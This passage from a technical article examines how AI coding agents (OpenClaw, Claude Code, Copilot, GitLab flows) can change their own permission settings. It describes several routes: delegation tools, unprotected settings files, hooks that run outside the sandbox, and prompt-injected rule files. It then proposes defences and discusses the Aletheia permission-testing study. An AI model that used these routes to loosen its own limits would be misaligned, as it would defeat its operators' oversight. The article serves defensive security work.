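The argument is weaker if the operator has turned off some of the agent's tools. OpenClaw warns that explicitly choosing Full Access can authorise changes that let the agent run code on the host, even if the operator has denied it the tools for running commands and editing files. In that setup, the delegation tool gives the agent a power it wouldn't otherwise have. The changes also outlast the run and may affect other agents that share the same settings.

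Operators can require approval even with Full Access:

```
tools.openclaw.autoApproveChanges = false
```

Setting this to `true` gives the agent standing permission to make changes. An agent can't use the delegation tool to give itself this permission, because OpenClaw requires the operator to make or approve any change that broadens it.

The effect of an injected request therefore depends mostly on the run:

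| Situation | What happens to an injected request for a dangerous setting |
|---|---|
| The `gateway` tool in April, with the setting missing from the denylist | The change takes effect without a prompt |
| The `gateway` tool since September | The tool can't make the change |
| The delegation tool in a restricted run without standing permission | A person has to approve the change |
| The delegation tool with Full Access and the default approval setting | The change takes effect without a prompt if OpenClaw permits that operation |

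For someone with Full Access, the bottom row is worryingly similar to the top one. The developers have fixed the problem the advisories described, but an operator who wants a person to approve every delegated change has to turn off automatic approval.

### Other ways to the same settings

OpenClaw advises operators to deny four tools to any agent that handles untrusted content. The list includes `gateway` but not the delegation tool, `openclaw`, so an operator who copies the list leaves `openclaw` available. This may be deliberate, since restricted runs need approval anyway. An operator who doesn't want the agent to request changes at all can also deny `openclaw`. OpenClaw puts both `gateway` and `openclaw` in `group:automation`.

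Chat commands could also change a protected setting, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw*, an advisory about a flaw fixed in version 2026.3.24. `config.patch` let only administrators change who could message the agent through a chat service. One chat command changed the same setting without repeating the permission check, so a program with ordinary write permission could use it to get around the rule. The flaw involved a connected program, but the same kind of gap can arise with a model's requests.

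The most direct alternative is to edit the configuration file. OpenClaw keeps this file in the `.openclaw` folder in the user's home directory, and warns operators that giving an agent's file tools access to the whole home directory can expose it. OpenClaw's change history can detect edits made outside the program, including those made while the Gateway was off. It records which settings changed but not their new values, so an operator who sees an unexpected entry has to open the file to find them.

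## Keeping settings out of an agent's reach

OpenClaw's developers removed one tool's ability to write configuration, but this leaves other ways to change it. Blocking them all requires a more general rule that a process must not be able to change the limits placed on it.

The rule also has to cover anything the process can cause to happen later. For example, a sandboxed command that cannot edit its own limits might still be able to add a line to `.bashrc`, a file of commands that the shell runs when it starts. The next time somebody opens a terminal, the shell runs that line outside the sandbox.

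To help keep settings out of an agent's reach, an operator can store the policy where the agent can't write, enforce it in a separate process, lock it at startup, and accept changes only as typed requests that a person reviews. Each measure can fail, so they work best together.

Suppose an agent is repairing a project's tests. One test downloads a sample file from `files.example.com`, but the sandbox allows connections only to `packages.example.com`. The agent needs `files.example.com` added to the sandbox's list of allowed domains.

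### Storing the policy where the agent can't write

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox stops shell commands from writing to its `settings.json` files at any scope, or to the managed settings directory. An agent's command to add `files.example.com` to one of these files would fail.

The sandbox doesn't apply to Claude's file-editing tools, so they might still make the same edit if the user approves it or has turned off approval prompts. A file that only an administrator can write to is safer because the operating system blocks those tools too.

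A program can also fail to protect a settings file that doesn't exist yet. NVD's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes this flaw in Claude Code's Linux sandbox. The sandbox protected a project's `settings.json` only if the file existed at startup, and it left the surrounding folder writable. If the file was missing, malicious code in the sandbox could create it and add a hook, which Claude Code would run outside the sandbox after a restart. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2.

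Claude Code's managed settings override those from every other scope. Until version 2.1.75, the program on Windows read them from a folder inside `C:\ProgramData` without checking who owned the folder, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *Claude Code* (2026). Ordinary users can create folders there, so on a shared computer, someone without administrator rights could supply managed settings for everyone else.

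An operator can also undo the protection by giving the agent access to a powerful service. Anthropic warns that letting sandboxed commands use the socket that controls Docker effectively gives them access to the host machine, where the policy file is stored.

### Enforcing the policy in a separate process

Protecting the file does little good if the agent can tamper with the program that enforces its settings. If the process that runs the agent's code also checks each address against the allowlist, that code may be able to skip the check. A process outside the sandbox can do the check instead.

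Claude Code uses a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of others. When the test tries to download its file, this happens:

1. The sandbox sends the connection to the proxy. On Linux, the command has its own isolated network, so a connection that tries to skip the proxy fails.
2. The proxy looks for `files.example.com` on the allowlist and doesn't find it.
3. Claude Code asks the user whether to permit the domain. If the user agrees, the domain goes on the list and later commands can use it without a prompt.

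If an administrator sets `allowManagedDomainsOnly` in managed settings, the proxy refuses unlisted domains without asking and ignores any domains that users or projects have added.

A proxy needs to be the agent's only route to the network. Operators often direct programs to a proxy with environment variables such as `HTTP_PROXY`, but some programs ignore them. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives the example of Node.js, where the `fetch` function, used to request web pages, ignores these variables by default. The guide describes a stricter setup in which the agent's container has no network connection, only a socket that leads to the proxy.

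The proxy can also hold credentials that the agent should never see. In the web version of Claude Code, the sandbox contains only a limited credential for Git. When the agent pushes code to GitHub, a proxy outside the sandbox checks the request, including whether it goes to the right branch, and then adds the real access token. The real token never enters the sandbox, so malicious code running there can't steal it.

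Claude Code's built-in proxy allows or blocks connections by host name and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. If an operator permits `github.com`, the agent may be able to send private data to somebody else's account there. Code in the sandbox might also be able to use a permitted name to reach a different host. An operator can reduce these risks with a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but then has to install the proxy's certificate authority in the agent's environment.

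The sandbox and the host also share a kernel, so a flaw in it could let a process escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and gVisor, a program for isolating containers, handles most kernel requests instead of passing them to the host's kernel. Both take more work to set up, and gVisor can make some file-heavy jobs 10 to 200 times slower, according to Anthropic.

### Fixing the policy at startup

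An agent runtime can read its policy once, before the model has seen any web pages or project files, and keep that copy until the session ends. This would have delayed the Copilot attack, which depended on VS Code applying an edited setting immediately. Claude Code doesn't keep a fixed copy of most of its settings during a session either.

If the agent in the example somehow added `files.example.com` to a fixed list, the download would still fail in the current session but would work in the next one, which reads the edited file. The hook in the previously missing `settings.json` relied on the same delay.

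The runtime can check at startup whether anyone has changed the policy file without approval. For example, it could store a hash of the last approved version somewhere the agent can't write and refuse to start if the current file doesn't match.

A fixed policy also delays changes that improve security. Suppose an administrator learns that somebody has taken over `packages.example.com` and removes it from the list. A session that has been open for a week would keep connecting to it. The runtime can avoid this by permitting a domain only if it is on both the startup list and the current one:

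| What happened during the session | List at startup | List in the file now | Permitted in this session |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent added a domain | `packages.example.com` | `packages.example.com`, `files.example.com` | `packages.example.com` |
| The administrator removed a domain | `packages.example.com` | Empty | None |

A change during the session can only tighten the limit, just as a lower scope can tighten a limit but never loosen it.

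The agent could get around the rule by starting a new session, which would read the edited file. The runtime therefore needs to either apply the original session's limits to any session the agent starts or let only people start sessions.

### Reviewing a typed request

If the first three measures work, the agent can't add the domain at all, even though the project may really need it. It has to ask. OpenClaw's typed operations are one way to do this, and a request for the missing domain could look like this:

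```
operation    add one network domain
domain       files.example.com
applies to   this project, until 1 December at 18:00 UTC
reason       "The tests download a sample file" (written by the model)

before       packages.example.com
after        packages.example.com
             files.example.com
```

The runtime should produce the before-and-after comparison instead of relying on the model's description. This request can only add one domain, whereas a reviewer would have to check every line of an edited settings file for unrelated changes. The runtime can also reject a dangerous value, such as a wildcard that permits every domain, before anyone sees it.

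The comparison should show the settings' effective values. If the administrator has turned on `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, a request to add the domain to the project's own list would change that list but not which domains are permitted. A reviewer who saw only the edited file would approve the request and not know why the test still failed.

If the reviewer approves a change that takes effect, a program outside the sandbox saves it. The next session loads the new list, and the proxy lets the download through. This is a lot of work for one sample file, so the process suits occasional changes.

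Anthropic's deployment guide suggests a simpler way to review file changes in general. An overlay filesystem keeps the agent's changes in a separate layer, where a person can inspect them before applying or discarding them. An operator could use this for changes to settings too, but the reviewer would see ordinary file edits, which are harder to check than a typed request.

Review fails when the reviewer can't judge the request. Few people know who controls `files.example.com`, and a prompt injection could supply both the domain and a believable reason for adding it. The runtime could help by showing where the domain came from. A domain in a test the user wrote last year deserves more trust than one from a web page the agent just read.

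*When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) found that answering a permission request can rewrite lasting policy, so replies to these requests need limits too.

### Treating project settings as untrusted input

Shared settings save a team time because everyone who copies the project gets the same tools and rules. They also let anyone who can edit the repository affect everyone who opens it.

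GitLab, a service for storing and building software, can run AI agents in automated jobs called flows. A file in the repository, `.gitlab/duo/agent-config.yml`, contains the commands that prepare the environment for each flow. GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution* warns that these commands run with the credentials of the person who starts the flow, even if somebody else wrote them.

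If a new developer edits the file and a senior colleague later starts a flow, the new developer's commands run with credentials issued for the senior colleague. These preparation commands run outside the sandbox GitLab uses for its agents, in an environment that contains the colleague's access token and Git password.

GitLab advises teams to block direct changes to the main branch and require approval from trusted maintainers or the named owners of the file being changed. This works only if reviewers recognise a harmful command. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, argue that developers tend to see configuration files as harmless metadata and so review them less carefully than code.

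Donenfeld and Vanunu work for the security company Check Point, and they found three flaws in how Claude Code handled project files. Anthropic had fixed all three before the two researchers published the details on 25 February 2026:

| Flaw | Reported | Fix completed | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unclear warning before a project's hooks ran | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 1.0.87 |
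| Tool servers that started before the user had agreed | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 1.0.111 |
| Requests that could expose the user's API key before the user had agreed | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 2.0.65 |

The hooks flaw was partly a documentation failure. When someone opened a new folder, Claude Code asked whether they trusted its files but didn't explain that agreeing would let the project's hooks run commands without another prompt. According to GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), Anthropic fixed this by making the warning clearer. The new warning doesn't protect users who agree without reading it.

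A project can also include servers that give the model extra tools. Claude Code had two settings that approved these servers automatically, and it accepted both from the project's own settings file. A project could therefore approve its own servers, and their startup commands ran before the user could answer the trust question. GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) confirms that project code could run before the user had agreed. Claude Code now waits for the user's approval regardless of the project's settings.

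In the third flaw, a project could set `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to an attacker's address. Claude Code then sent requests containing the user's API key to that address before the user had answered the trust question. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* also attributes the flaw to these early requests. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a stolen key could also give access to files colleagues had stored in a shared workspace. Anthropic fixed the flaw by delaying the requests until the user agrees.

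The last two flaws came from doing things in the wrong order:

```
unsafe    read the project's settings → act on them → ask about trust
safer     ask about trust → read the project's settings → act on them
```

GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) describes a similar mistake in Claude Code, which read the permission mode set in a project's files before deciding whether to ask if the user trusted the folder. If that mode bypassed approval prompts, the trust question never appeared. Version 2.1.53 fixed this, but project files could still set that mode until version 2.1.257, so a user who trusted a folder could start a session without approval prompts.

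Fixing these settings one at a time has the same weakness as OpenClaw's denylist. A safer runtime would treat every project setting the way Claude Code treats permission rules, ignoring any that loosens a protection until the user trusts the folder. After that, it would accept only settings on a short allowlist.

Trust also needs to expire when the files change. Someone may trust a folder in March, then receive an ordinary code update in June that includes a colleague's new hook. The runtime could store a hash of the settings the user accepted and show a before-and-after comparison if they change.

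### How Claude Code and VS Code compare

Claude Code and Copilot's agent mode in VS Code both restrict changes to settings files, but in different ways:

| | Claude Code | Copilot in VS Code |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for settings files | The sandbox blocks changes by shell commands (documentation from June 2026), including the creation of a missing project file (since 2.1.2) | The agent can't edit files outside the open project, and VS Code asks before it changes certain sensitive files inside (since the August 2025 release) |
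| What can still change them | File-editing tools, if the permission checks allow it | The agent, if the user confirms the change |
| What administrators can do | Forbid bypass mode with `disableBypassPermissionsMode` | Use Copilot's enterprise controls, which also make VS Code disable Claude and Codex unless an administrator permits them |

OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI have their own bypass flags, so a company that allows several agents has to find and test a control for each.

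An administrator can test an agent by asking it to add a harmless key to its own settings file, first with a shell command and then with its editing tool. The administrator can also try to start the agent in bypass mode from an ordinary user's account. These tests are worth repeating after updates, since several of the flaws described here were in protections that people had reason to believe worked.

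### Approval fatigue and predefined limits

Both programs rely on a person to approve some settings changes, but people who see too many prompts may stop reading them. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue".

The alternative is to decide in advance which folders and domains the agent can use, then let it work within those limits without asking. Anthropic says sandboxing reduced approval prompts by 84% in its internal use.

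Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured this. The figure also counts only prompts, so it can't show whether people read the remaining 16 more carefully or approve fewer harmful actions. Both seem likely, but testing this would require planting harmful requests among the ordinary ones and counting how many people approve.

Predefined limits also make some mistakes more serious. A limit set too loosely applies to every command, while a careless approval of a single command lets only that command run.

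Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer by default, including the folder that holds the user's keys for logging in to other machines. If the user later opens network access to a broad domain such as `github.com`, a command might be able to read a key and send it out without a prompt. Anthropic recommends blocking access to credential folders with `denyRead`. Administrators can also set `allowManagedReadPathsOnly` to stop developers from reopening blocked folders in their own settings.

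The limits can also loosen over time. Each domain a user approves stays on the list, so after a year the agent may have access to dozens of domains it needed only once. Giving each approval an expiry date would help.

When Anthropic introduced the sandbox in October 2025, it said that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". In its June 2026 documentation, it more cautiously called the sandbox "not a complete isolation boundary". The later description is more accurate, given the flaw that let sandboxed code create a settings file and run commands outside the sandbox.

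Prompts are still useful where a limit is too coarse to separate safe actions from risky ones. For instance, if a list of allowed domains includes a package registry, an agent can both download packages and publish them. A prompt before publishing would be rare enough that people might read it.

### Testing which permissions a task needs

Someone still has to decide how strict the limits should be. Ideally, an agent would have only the permissions its task requires, but these are hard to know in advance. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to identify them by running the task.

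Aletheia examines rule files, such as `AGENTS.md`, which contain instructions for agents working on a project. An attacker can add a harmful instruction to one of these files. Aletheia tests whether the agent needs the permissions the instructions call for.

In one example from the paper, a developer asks an agent to rename a function. The project's rule file contains an instruction to upload an archive to another server first. A model translates this instruction into three permissions: reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the server.

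Aletheia runs the task once with all three permissions. It then runs the task three more times, removing a different permission each time. The agent sees the same instructions in every run, and each run starts from the original project. Aletheia flags a permission if three conditions hold:

```
the result passes its tests with all permissions
and   it passes without this permission
and   removing this permission really reduced the agent's access
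```

The last condition is necessary because permissions can overlap. If the agent has permission to read a whole folder, removing its permission to read one file in that folder has no effect. The renamed function would pass its tests, but this wouldn't show that the agent could work without the file.

Shi and colleagues tested Aletheia on 314 malicious rule files and 85 harmless ones. It flagged all of the malicious files and three of the harmless ones. Testing a harmless file took an average of 44.35 seconds and cost about $0.22. A file that calls for more permissions may cost more to test, because each permission adds a run.

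An error rate of three in 85 sounds low, but it could produce a lot of false alarms in practice, because most real rule files are probably harmless. Suppose 10 out of every 10,000 files are malicious, and Aletheia performs as well as it did in the study:

```
malicious files flagged    10
harmless files flagged     9,990 × 3/85 ≈ 353
alarms that are false      353 ÷ 363 ≈ 97%
```

A reviewer would have to check 363 files to find the 10 malicious ones. This is still much better than reading all 10,000, and Aletheia reports the unnecessary permission, so each check should be fairly quick.

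The study may also make the problem look easier than it is. Every test used the same task, renaming a function, and the same model, GPT-5.5. Renaming requires hardly any special access, so almost any request to read credentials or contact a server is unnecessary. The same request would be harder to judge in a task that involves publishing software, where the agent does need to upload something. The malicious files came from an existing collection, so they weren't written to evade Aletheia.

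Shi and colleagues warn that an unnecessary permission isn't proof of an attack, since a project may have a good reason for a step that one task doesn't need. If a task fails without a permission, that also doesn't prove the task needed it, because the agent may have chosen a bad plan or run out of time.

An operator could use Aletheia's results to draft limits for a type of task, but shouldn't remove every flagged permission at once. If an agent has two editing tools and can finish the job with either, Aletheia would flag both, because the task succeeds when only one is missing. The agent may fail if it loses both, so the operator would need to rerun the task with all the limits in place before relying on them.
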